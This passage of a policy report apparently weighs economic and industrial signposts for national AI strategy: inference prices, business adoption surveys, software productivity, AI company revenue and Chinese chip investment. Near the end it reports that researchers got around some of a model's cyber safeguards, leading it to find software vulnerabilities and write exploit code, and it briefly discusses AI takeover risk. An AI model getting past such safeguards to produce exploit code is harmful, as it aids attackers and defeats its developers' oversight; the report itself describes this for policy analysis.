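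The costs in this example are sensitive to the assumed rates. With a 5-fold fall and an 18-fold rise, last year's task would cost $2 and this year's hardest task would cost $180. At Zhu's 40 percent decline, last year's task would still cost $6, assuming it took the same number of tokens.

An adoption-first government should plan around the price of a fixed level of capability, because that price determines when schools, hospitals and small firms can afford it. A frontier-first government has to pay for the hardest tasks as soon as AI can do them, because its security services can't wait a year for prices to fall. The list price per token matters for managing existing contracts but has little bearing on the choice of strategy.

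The gap between the two trends can also provide early warning. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* notes that models do better on many tasks when users spend more on running them, while the cost of a given level of performance falls quickly. An evaluator with a small budget will therefore underestimate what people will soon be able to do cheaply. If costs fall 10-fold a year, tests that spend $1,000 on each task show what will be possible for $100 next year and $10 the year after, which gives a government more lead time for the money than most other indicators do.

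### Whether inference costs will slow progress

Rising frontier costs could also hold back AI itself. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord criticizes people for extrapolating METR's time horizons without considering what the work costs. A model that can do a week's work is of limited use if it costs more than hiring a person to do it.

Ord's argument, as Epoch AI summarises it, starts from OpenAI's chart of its o1 model's results on competition mathematics. Using 100 times as much inference raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while using 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 percent, roughly half the gain. Matching the gain from inference would therefore take two such increases in training, or 10,000 times as much. Ord also argues that reinforcement learning helps largely by teaching models to make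 good use of longer outputs, which users pay for every time they run the model.

Epoch AI accepts that new abilities are often expensive at first but expects their prices to fall quickly. If an AI system could copy a complicated website for $50,000, a 10-fold yearly fall would cut that to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Epoch AI also thinks the 10,000-fold figure is based on too little data, because OpenAI's chart had few points and no numbers on the horizontal axis, and adds that training methods have probably improved since. But it concedes that the price decline may slow, because very small models may never make good general agents and distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than their other abilities suggest.

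Ord and Epoch AI could both be right, because Ord is mainly concerned with the newest models and Epoch AI with how their costs change later. The difference matters most when AI progress is fast. A tax office can wait two years for the price to fall to $500, but a developer automating its own research needs the best model now and will pay the launch price if the work is worth it.

Redwood Research offers more direct evidence by comparing the cost of AI with the cost of human labour on the same tasks. The ratio of AI cost to human cost at each model's 50 percent time horizon has not increased across successive frontier models. Capping AI spending at 1/32 of the human cost barely slowed the growth in horizons, which still doubled about every three months. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, a 16-hour task costs $800 in human labour, so the cap would allow $25 for the AI.

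Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* explains that the absolute cost of AI labour is misleading because people also charge more for longer tasks. AI labour becomes less competitive only if its cost rises as a share of what a person would charge. On this evidence, cost is not yet slowing progress, at least on the kind of tidy, checkable tasks METR uses. A ratio of AI cost to human cost that climbed towards one with each new model would be a good signpost for a slow world, and evaluators could calculate it from records they already keep.

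Expensive inference would also reduce what a government gains from having a model's weights. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that open-weight models will become somewhat less important if developers greatly increase the inference used to serve customers. A country that downloads a strong model still has to pay for the chips to run it. The effect depends on whether developers use the extra inference to serve customers or to train better models internally.

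### Price falls in fast and slow worlds

Falling inference prices are a good reason to expect more adoption, but a weaker reason to make it the national priority. They seem to favour an adoption-first strategy because a government can let others pay for the frontier and buy the same capability cheaply a year later. But prices fall for rivals too, so no country gains an advantage from the fall itself. Businesses will also buy a $1 service without the subsidy they might have needed at $10. If Ding is right that skills separate good adopters from bad ones, a price collapse should lead a government to spend less on subsidising AI use and more on training people.

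A collapse in inference prices is ambiguous evidence about the pace of AI progress. Prices can fall even when progress is slow, because of competition, better chips and small models that imitate large ones. If progress were fast, AI researchers would also find more efficient algorithms, which would make prices fall faster still.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate the contribution of algorithms to falling prices by studying open-weight models, whose prices should stay close to cost because anyone can host them. For these models, the cost of achieving a given GPQA score fell 4.6-fold a year. Cheaper hardware accounted for a factor of about 1.4, leaving 3.2 for algorithms. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth in chip performance per dollar slightly higher, at 49 percent a year, which would reduce the algorithmic factor only to 3.1.

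This remainder is close to the software efficiency gain that would accelerate in an intelligence explosion. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses it as one of four estimates of efficiency progress. If automated research doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, the yearly gain would rise from 3.2-fold to about 10-fold (3.2²). Including hardware improvements, prices would then fall about 15-fold a year instead of 4.6-fold. An unusually steep fall is therefore weak evidence for a fast world, where a government may need to do more at the frontier.

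The evidence would also arrive late, because each sample covers 19 months and the estimates are noisy. The 90 percent interval around 3.2 runs from 1.5 to 6.8, which implies a standard error of about 0.45 in natural logarithms. Doubling the pace would add 1.17 to the logarithm. The difference between two equally noisy samples would have a standard error of 0.64, so even a true doubling would fall short of two standard errors. Suppose a 10-fold yearly fall in prices has a probability of 0.7 in a fast world and 0.5 in a slow one. Observing that fall would raise a government's estimated probability of a fast world from 30 percent to only about 38 percent.

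### The premium for the newest model

The extra amount users pay for the newest model might be more informative than falling prices. This premium should grow if AI progress is fast, as the best models pull further ahead of cheaper ones, and shrink if progress is slow, as cheaper models become good enough for most work.

The premium for frontier models was large in late 2026. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026), a study of AI agents that analyse data, used models whose list prices on 6 October ranged from $0.40 to $50 per million output tokens. The same basic agent cost 154 times as much per task on GPT-6 Astra ($8.46) as on a GLM model ($0.055). The true gap may be wider, because the GLM figure is an upper bound. Splitting the work among several coordinated agents multiplied the cost by 1.7 to 4 on average, depending on the type of model.

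Zhu estimated how the price of extra capability changed over time, and the direction of the change depends on which benchmarks are included. With all ten benchmarks linking old and new models, a model one standard deviation more capable than another cost about 3.5 times as much per token in the 13 months to February 2025, and about 1.9 times as much in the 13 months to July 2026. A shrinking premium like this would suggest a slow world. However, six of the ten benchmarks showed signs of contamination, meaning that test questions may have leaked into training data. Without those six, the premium rose from about 1.3 times to 1.6 times.

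List prices are also only what sellers ask. A developer may sell its newest model below cost to win customers, or charge more because it is short of chips. A government can get better data from its own purchasing records by tracking how often agencies pay for the newest model when a cheaper one is available, and whether they later go back to the cheaper one.

### Chip rents and rationing

Chip rental prices reflect demand that model prices miss, including demand from companies that use chips for research and sell nothing. Since performance per dollar improves by 49 percent a year, a chip of a given design should rent for about a third less each year if supply keeps up with demand. For example, a hypothetical chip that rents for $3 an hour today should rent for about $2 an hour next year. If it still rents for $3, demand has outgrown supply.

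However, this could easily happen in a slow world. Investor enthusiasm would raise rents, and so would a shortage of one component. Memory rose from 52 percent of the component costs of AI chips in early 2024 to 63 percent by May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. A problem at a few memory factories could therefore look like a surge in demand for AI.

Sellers can ration instead of raising prices, using usage limits, queues or priority for large customers. There were signs of pressure on supply in 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes a May analysis by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, who found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. Zhu's price index stopped falling during the same months, which could be explained by either a shortage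 or a lack of cheap new models.

Any shortage is likely to be worst for frontier models. In October Epoch AI estimated that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. Limited access doesn't always mean a shortage, though. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its cyber abilities.

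Rationing would be most informative if a developer turned away paying customers while using more chips for its own AI researchers. A company in a slow world would have little reason to give up that revenue. If the chance of seeing this were 50 percent in a fast world and 15 percent in a slow one, seeing it would raise a government's estimate that it is in a fast world from 30 percent to 59 percent. That would be enough to switch strategy if switching wrongly and failing to switch were equally harmful. Only the developer knows how it divides its chips, so a government would need the confidential reports on compute use that Chan and colleagues proposed.

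A shortage would also weaken the plan of waiting for prices to fall, because a state can't benefit from low prices if suppliers won't sell to it. Middle powers negotiating access to closed models should therefore ask for reserved computing capacity as well as a good price.

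## Adoption, revenue and productivity data

Cheap inference does little for a country whose organisations don't use it. National output can rise only after firms try AI, use it for a good part of their work and produce more as a result. Each step takes time, so statistics on later steps lag behind those on earlier ones. These statistics are necessary for running an adoption-first strategy but much less useful for deciding whether to have one.

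### How many firms use AI

Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a nationally representative sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI. Until November 2025 it asked about AI "in producing goods or services", but it now asks about AI in "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). A bakery that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

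Under the new wording, AI use stayed between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). TechInformed, reporting on a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, puts it at just over 21 percent for the second quarter.

The change of wording had a large effect. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*, written soon after a data release on 20 November 2025, used the old question to estimate that 11 percent of American workers were using AI, weighting firms by employment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, used the new question and found 32 percent, also weighted by employment, between November 2025 and January 2026. Adoption can't have tripled in a few weeks. A trigger set at 20 percent of employment would have fired because officials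 had rewritten a question, much as METR's change of tasks shortened its doubling time. Poleg marks the change with a break in his chart of the series.

The choice of respondents matters as much. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figure with a survey of individuals, 41 percent of whom used generative AI for work in November 2025. A survey of about 6,000 executives in four countries, summarised in @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), gives a much higher figure for American firms. The highest figure comes from a survey of graduates of a Goldman Sachs training programme for small businesses, reported in The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Only 15 percent of those businesses had fully integrated AI into their core operations.

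| Who answered | What counts as use | Date | US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms of all sizes | AI in any business function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% |
| The same firms, weighted by employment | AI in any business function | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Individuals | Generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Executives | Any AI technology in the firm | November 2025 to January 2026 | 78% |
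| Graduates of a small-business programme | Any AI tool | August 2026 | 86% |

A government can follow any one of these series over time, but it can compare its own figure with another country's only if the same kind of respondent answered the same question in both. The executive survey allows this comparison. The share of firms using AI was 78 percent in the United States, 71 percent in Britain, 65 percent in Germany and 59 percent in Australia. These figures are a poor measure of how much firms rely on AI, because the executives used it for only about an hour and a half a week on average, and 28 percent never used it.

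The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within six months. In the third quarter of 2023, their answers implied that the share of users would grow by more than 25 percent, but it grew by 14 percent. Their expectations were more accurate by late 2025, when just over 20 percent expected to be using AI six months later and just over 21 percent turned out to be. A government can therefore use the answers to estimate the adoption rate about six months ahead at no extra cost.

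### Agents at work and profits

Depth of use is harder to measure. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people that the consulting firm McKinsey ran in May and June. Among respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 40 percent said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent.

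In McKinsey's survey, 37 percent of respondents credited AI with any effect on operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. Only about 6 percent attributed at least 5 percent of that profit to AI and called its value significant. Yet 80 percent said AI had made them personally more productive. Nearly three quarters of the most successful group had fundamentally redesigned how work gets done, compared with a quarter of the rest. This fits the history of earlier technologies, but McKinsey sells advice on such redesigns, and successful companies may have more money to spend on them.

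In the four-country survey of executives, 89 percent of firms had seen no effect from AI on productivity between 2023 and 2025. The executives expected a total gain of 1.4 percent over the following three years.

Firms now predict their use of AI well but still predict its consequences badly. In 2025, 32 percent of respondents to McKinsey's survey expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, and a year later 14 percent reported that it had. The share expecting cuts has since risen to 39 percent, but a ministry planning unemployment support should be suspicious of that figure.

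### Code written and software shipped

Programmers took up AI earlier and more heavily than most workers, so gains in output should appear in software first. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that gave them unlimited use of AI coding tools. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told them to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues check. By April 2026 the average developer was submitting 44 a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025.

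Other things changed at the company during those months, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting with AI, relative to colleagues in the same month. Their preferred estimate was that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave gains of 14 and 18 percent, neither clearly different from zero, but these methods probably understate an effect that grows with use. The gain was about 12 percent when a developer first used AI and kept rising for months. It was also larger in newer code, at 44 percent in projects started since 2022 and a statistically uncertain 12 percent in older ones.

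Reviewers absorbed the extra work, each handling twice as many pull requests as before. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed automatically rose from 19 to 84 percent. Developers undid changes at the same rate as before, so there was no obvious collapse in quality. He and colleagues regard the company as an unusually favourable case, and a government should read its results as close to the best that firms could achieve in 2026.

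More pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub through three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone. Together the tools raised commits, or saved sets of changes, by 180 percent, the number of projects developers worked on by 50 percent, and releases of finished software by 30 percent. The paper also examined four app marketplaces. New apps had become more common, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may have needed longer to find them. The data leave out software that companies build for themselves, where some of the gains may be.

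Their explanation is that people still do the later steps, such as reviewing code and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two count equally, an assumption made here to keep the arithmetic simple, then:

output = (½ × *C*^(−3) + ½ × *H*^(−3))^(−1/3)

Here *C* is the amount of code and *H* is the human effort on the next step, both equal to 1 before AI. Doubling the code raises output by 21 percent. Infinite code would raise it by only 26 percent, because human effort stays the same. The same limit may explain why Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast when its staff rated themselves 12 times as productive.

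A government could track how much of the gain in commits reaches releases. Demirer and colleagues found that commits rose 36 percent and releases 10 percent with autocomplete, so the gain in releases was 28 percent of the gain in commits. For all three generations together, the ratio was 17 percent. AI was therefore getting better at writing code faster than it was relieving the human bottleneck. A sustained rise in the ratio would mean AI had begun to take over reviewing and deciding as well, which is closer to what a fast world requires.

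### Young workers

If AI were replacing people, beginners would probably lose out first, because their tasks are the easiest to hand over. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and finds no widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. This gap was 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

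About half of the 19 percent employment gap comes from growth in the comparison group, rather than a fall in the exposed group. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports in its summary of results that employment from November 2022 fell by 11 percent in the exposed group and rose by 10 percent in the comparison group. Exposed-group employment therefore fell by 19 percent relative to the comparison group (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

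Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, blame remote work instead. Beginners learn by watching colleagues and need supervision, and both are harder at a distance. The jobs people can do from home are also largely those exposed to AI (rank correlation 0.77). Software developers are near the top of both rankings and electricians near the bottom. An analyst who looks only at AI can therefore easily mistake an effect of remote work for an effect of AI.

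Using 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, Lambert and Schindler found that exposure to remote work or to AI, taken alone, predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of hiring by 2025. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained and that of AI shrank sharply, often becoming indistinguishable from zero. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* raises a simpler problem with the AI explanation, that the relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. Lambert and Schindler also cite a Danish study that linked surveys of AI use to official employment records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

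Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reply that the gap they found survives controls for remote work, that exposed young workers were back at roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and that the declines are concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to help with them. They concede that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that it is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys, and that some of the trends began before AI was widespread. They don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap.

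The gap's continued widening in 2026 is evidence that AI is at least part of the cause, because the shift to remote work was by then several years old. Lambert and Schindler's data end in 2025, so they can't yet be used to test this. Even if AI explained the whole gap, that would show only that existing models can do some beginners' work, which would be true whether AI progress is slow or fast.

### S-shaped curves and long delays

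The share of firms using a new technology usually traces an S: slow growth, then fast, then slow again. Firms learn from other users, who are scarce at the start, and near the end few non-users remain to persuade. In the simplest model:

yearly change in share = *k* × *s* × (1 − *s*)

Here *s* is the share already using the technology and *k* sets the speed. Adoption is about five times as fast at 50 percent as at 5 or 95 percent. Falling prices can produce the same shape without any learning, because a few firms would gain enough to buy at almost any price, most need a moderate price, and a few buy only when the price is very low.

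Early adoption data are a poor guide to how many firms will eventually use AI. Suppose that AI use among firms rose from 18 to 21 percent in six months, roughly what the Census Bureau found. The model predicts 36 percent after two years and 64 percent after five if every firm will eventually use AI, but 33 and 45 percent if only half ever will. These cases would be hard to distinguish in survey data before 2028, although the resulting economies would be very different.

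Productivity lags further behind. The economic historian Paul David showed in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, almost two decades after the first central power stations opened. They took about two more decades to reach half. Factory owners at first replaced one big steam engine with one big motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The large gains came after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Computers followed a similar path. Firms invested heavily in them from the 1970s, but the economist Robert Solow was still remarking on the missing productivity gains in 1987, and American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s.

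Measured productivity can even fall at first. If a company of 100 people takes five of them off their usual work for a year to redesign its procedures, it produces about 5 percent less that year with the same staff. The new procedures may be worth far more than the lost output, but national accounts mostly don't count them as an investment. An adoption programme in its early years might therefore be succeeding even if productivity is flat in 2026, though productivity would also be flat if the programme were failing.

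### GDP and the decisive period

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo rejects economic growth as a measure of how close the world is to transformative AI. He is concerned with the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. More capable AI would cause both that point and faster growth, but they need different capabilities and arrive after different delays, so growth is a poor guide to when the point of no return will come.

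He thinks the point of no return could easily come before AI speeds up the whole economy. For that speedup, AI has to be cheaper than the many workers it replaces, and companies have to design products, build factories and displace established competitors. Influencing a government or winning a war might take only one very capable system, even if it costs a million dollars a day to run. A state might also keep its best AI for itself, in which case little of it would ever reach the market. As a historical parallel, he notes that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, but world economic growth really picked up only around 1850. He warns against relying heavily on such analogies.

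The same reasoning applies to a government worried about a rival's lead rather than a loss of human control. If a few months of automated research decide who leads, the result will show up in GDP only afterwards.

Kokotajlo also considers the reply that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be decisive, so large economic effects should appear earlier, and their absence is evidence that the danger is distant. He answers that once AI has automated, say, 30 percent of human tasks, it may well also have the skills for a takeover. But he agrees that the market value of leading AI companies would be a much better measure than GDP. The reply is strongest here, because effects too small to move a national economy can still be obvious in one industry or one company's accounts. AI has also plainly changed how programmers work since he wrote, so nobody can now cite the absence of major applications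 as a reason for calm.

Year-to-year noise makes GDP even slower to show AI's effect. Suppose that growth averages 2 percent a year and typically differs from that average by 1.5 points. If AI raises the average to 3 percent, analysts need nine years of data before the new average is two standard errors above the old one (2 × 1.5 / √9 = 1). If AI raises it to 6 percent, one year is enough, and the change would be obvious without a statistical test. GDP also counts data centre construction as investment, so it can rise during a building boom before AI has made anyone more productive.

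### Company revenue

Revenue is a faster signal than GDP because customers pay for AI every month. Mint put AI revenue at about $50 billion a year in late 2025 and cited an estimate from the bank JPMorgan Chase that large technology companies would need about $650 billion a year to justify their planned spending up to 2030. Revenue would have to grow 13-fold to reach that level, or 67 percent a year for five years.

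Revenue has since grown quickly, but the public figures differ greatly in quality. OpenAI's chief financial officer said on the record that its annualised revenue (usually the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve) had passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News. In August 2026 The Business Times reported a figure above $40 billion, and in late September Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported nearly $70 billion in annual recurring revenue. Reuters, citing a single source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had exceeded $65 billion by the end of July.

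Whether a trigger fires could depend on which of these figures a government believes. Revenue doubled in seven and a half months, from $20 billion at the end of 2025 to $40 billion in mid-August. If the September figure is right, revenue doubled every five months on average over the nine months. It would also have risen by about three quarters in under seven weeks, and a change in the definition of revenue is at least as likely an explanation for that as a surge in sales. A government should base triggers on figures that the company has confirmed and that use the same definition each time, and ask the company about any others.

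Confirmed figures can also mislead. Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter of 2026. They roughly tripled in those three months, and would have to triple in each of the next three quarters to grow 80-fold over the year. Adding up companies' revenues counts some money more than once. If a customer pays $20 for a coding assistant, whose maker pays $12 to a model developer, which pays $6 to a cloud company, the three companies report $38 in total revenue, although the customer spent only $20. Chip sales are the best documented figures because Nvidia, as a listed company, publishes its accounts, but they measure what developers and cloud companies invest, not what their customers find useful.

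A long stall in revenue is better evidence of slow AI progress than rapid growth is of fast progress. Revenue could grow rapidly even if progress is slow, since thousands of firms are still discovering what existing models can do, and a developer making fast progress might even turn customers away to keep chips for research. A long stall is harder to reconcile with fast progress, because more capable models should find buyers and because a stall would leave less money for training new ones. The market value that Kokotajlo preferred reacts even sooner than revenue, but it reflects investors' enthusiasm as well as their information.

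### Whose models other countries use

An adoption-first government also wants foreigners to build on its companies' systems. The headline of @IT's article on the RedMonk analysis puts the Chinese share of the AI models that companies use at more than 60 percent, up from far less a year and a half earlier. The implications for strategy depend on what that share counts. It could be downloads, rented use or adapted models, and only one of these comes close to measuring dependence.

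| Measure | What inflates it | If the developer withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads of model weights | Automated systems that fetch the same files repeatedly | Existing copies keep working, but no newer ones arrive |
| Rented use, in tokens or spending | Large volumes of cheap, trivial work | Service can stop the same day |
| New models built on the original | Hobby projects that nobody uses | They keep working, and moving to another base takes time |

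Download counts are also a poor measure of use. One bank could download a model once and run it for 50,000 employees, while a student's script could download it 50 times for one experiment. A high count does show that foreign developers know a country's models and are learning to build with them, which may bring the country business later, but it doesn't show that the country could cut off their access.

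A ministry can use more foreign AI than another and still be less vulnerable to losing access. For example, a hypothetical ministry that runs Chinese open weights on its own servers for all its office work could carry on for years if relations broke down, though with an ageing model. Another that rents an American closed model for 60 percent of its office work could lose most of its service overnight. Rented open weights fall somewhere between, because another hosting company can usually supply the same model. A middle power can measure its dependence more directly than by its use of foreign AI if it switches off its main supplier for a day and times how long each agency takes to resume work on another model.

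Foreign market share shows whether an export strategy is working. It gives almost no evidence of how fast AI is advancing, because one country's models can displace another's whether both are improving quickly or slowly.

### Low adoption in either world

Most of the data from 2026 fit the slow world, in which gains come through years of adoption. About a fifth of American firms use AI, most executives see no effect on productivity, and much of the extra code never becomes software that people use. These data may not be enough to conclude that this is a slow world.

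Low adoption doesn't show that AI progress is slow, because institutions would adopt AI slowly even if progress were fast. A hospital still has to buy the system, check it against privacy law and retrain its nurses, however quickly the models improve. The research that would speed up AI progress takes place in a handful of companies, and completely automating their work would barely change the results of a survey of all American businesses. Low adoption in such a survey is therefore weak evidence about AI developers, though it is good evidence about hospitals and bakeries.

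Suppose the chance of the Census figure staying below 35 percent until the end of 2027, which is close to its present path, is 70 percent in a fast world and 85 percent in a slow one. A government that gave the fast world a 30 percent chance would lower that to 26 percent if the figure stayed below 35 percent and raise it to 46 percent otherwise. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, neither result would justify a change of strategy. These probabilities are invented, but the first two would have to be much further apart for low adoption to be reassuring.

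Low adoption does affect what a government should do within its strategy. If large firms are deploying agents while small ones make no progress, as McKinsey's respondents report, then training and advice for small firms probably achieve more than another subsidy for AI developers. Ding recommends a similar programme. This support is also worthwhile if AI advances quickly, because a country whose firms have already learned to reorganise around AI will be quicker to use later systems.

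## Rival investment and access to the best models

Adoption data from a country's own firms do not show what its rivals and suppliers are doing. A state can more safely put the frontier second if no rival is racing to reach it, which is why Sullivan and Feldman ask whether China is racing. A state that imports its AI can put adoption first only if someone will sell it good systems. Access to those systems can end quickly, as it did in June 2026 when the US government barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models and the company switched them off for everyone.

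### Spending, chips and computing power

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on capital projects in 2026, up 77 percent from $410 billion in 2025, according to Financial Times figures that Tom's Hardware reported. Chinese companies have announced much smaller sums. ByteDance, which created TikTok, planned to spend 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) in 2026, the Financial Times reported in December 2025. Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan ($53 billion) over three years, or about $18 billion a year. The four American companies therefore planned to spend about 18 times as much as the two Chinese ones.

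That ratio exaggerates the difference between the countries, because it omits Tencent, Huawei, China's state telecoms companies and its local governments. In mid-2025, Bank of America estimated that China's AI capital spending, including government money, would reach $84 billion to $98 billion that year. The four American companies spent four to five times as much. This comparison understates the difference, because it compares all of China with only four American firms, although the American total includes some of Amazon's spending on warehouses. Segal's figures for computing power in May 2025 also give a ratio of five to one.

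National totals show what a country could attempt, which may be very different from what it is attempting. In an invented example, the United States has 75 units of computing power and uses 5 for its largest training run, while China has 15 units in total. China could match that run with a third of its units, and it would then be racing despite the five-to-one gap in totals. If it instead spread its 15 units over hundreds of data centres that serve customers, it would be pursuing adoption. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with far less computing power than OpenAI used for GPT-5, so that model is no evidence that China was concentrating its chips on Moonshot.

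China's chip supply is limited at home and from abroad. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the US Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. American export controls also cover the fast memory that such chips need. HotHardware reported that in August 2026 Nvidia forecast revenue of $108 billion for its next quarter, assuming none from Chinese data centres.

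This shortage makes low Chinese spending hard to interpret, because a country that can't get chips will spend little on them whether or not it wants to race. China's behaviour when chips are on offer is more informative. In the summer of 2025 Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with export rules, and Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials were urging companies to avoid it. A government that expected the race to be over in two years would probably have taken every chip it could get, while one that expected a ten-year race might refuse them to guarantee Huawei customers. Discouraging purchases is therefore decent evidence that China isn't sprinting, but weak evidence that it isn't competing for the frontier over a longer period.

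### "AI Plus" and general AI

China's main AI policy promotes adoption. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued "AI Plus," a plan to spread AI through science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. It set targets of more than 70 percent penetration for a new generation of smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. These percentages can't be compared with the roughly one fifth of American firms that use AI, because a phone with an AI assistant could count towards the Chinese target even if its owner never used it at work. Two months later, the Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan called for full implementation of AI Plus.

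China's Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, said in April 2023 that the country should attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The phrase can be translated as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) or "general-purpose AI", and the two translations imply opposite strategies. A month later, Beijing's city government issued measures to promote the same thing. Company leaders are less ambiguous. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company was aiming for superintelligence, and DeepSeek's founder describes AGI as its goal.

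People who see China as an adopter point to AI Plus, its companies' open-weight models, and Chan's testimony that policymakers want a general-purpose technology. People who see it as a racer reply that publishing weights suits any follower that wants to win users, and that a country short of chips would emphasise adoption in public because it has no better option. They can also cite the Party's call, in its five-year recommendations, for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, which suggests Beijing thinks some of what they know is worth guarding.

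On the evidence up to late 2026, the adopter reading better describes what the Chinese state is doing, but it is much less reliable for predicting what China would do with more chips. Chinese companies' ambitions also differ from the state's priorities, as in the United States, so each reading could be right about a different group.

### Signs that are expensive to fake

Speeches are easy to make, and the speakers usually want something. A chief executive who promises superintelligence may be courting investors, and a local official who promises to lead in AI may be seeking a central government grant. Commitments of money, electricity and scarce hardware are more credible, although each has other possible explanations.

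| Sign | What makes it costly | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Long power contract for one site | The buyer usually pays even for power it doesn't use | Serving customers, or speculation on future demand |
| Large chip purchases | Billions of dollars, often paid early | Stockpiling before new export controls |
| One very large cluster with fast links between its chips | The links are expensive, and training benefits most from them | A prestige project, or serving very large models |
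| Moving chips from paying customers to research | The company gives up revenue | A short burst of work before a release |
| Speech or planning document | Almost nothing | Attracting investors, grants or talent |

Power contracts are probably a weaker sign in China than in the United States. China adds generating capacity much faster, so a company there gives up less when it reserves a large supply.

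A country can hide a very large training cluster, though it can't pretend for long to have one. Chinese companies can rent chips abroad or spread them over several smaller sites, and satellite images don't show what software is running inside a building. Suppose analysts would find a very large cluster half the time if China were racing and a tenth of the time if it were not. A government that put the chance of a race at 30 percent would raise it to 68 percent after finding one and lower it to 19 percent after finding none. If concealment halved the chance of finding a cluster when China was racing, the figures would be 52 and 26 percent, so both results would be less informative. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why intelligence agencies should track the movement of chips and engineers as well as look for buildings.

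### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, and Anthropic put it on general sale. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders.

Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter that put both models under export controls. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the controls covered every location outside the United States and all foreign persons. They made no exception for allies or for Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect at once, and the company had no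 reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, and says they could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion. S&P Global quotes Kessler telling members of Congress that the decision rested on the government's own risk assessment, not on a phone call from Amazon's chief executive.

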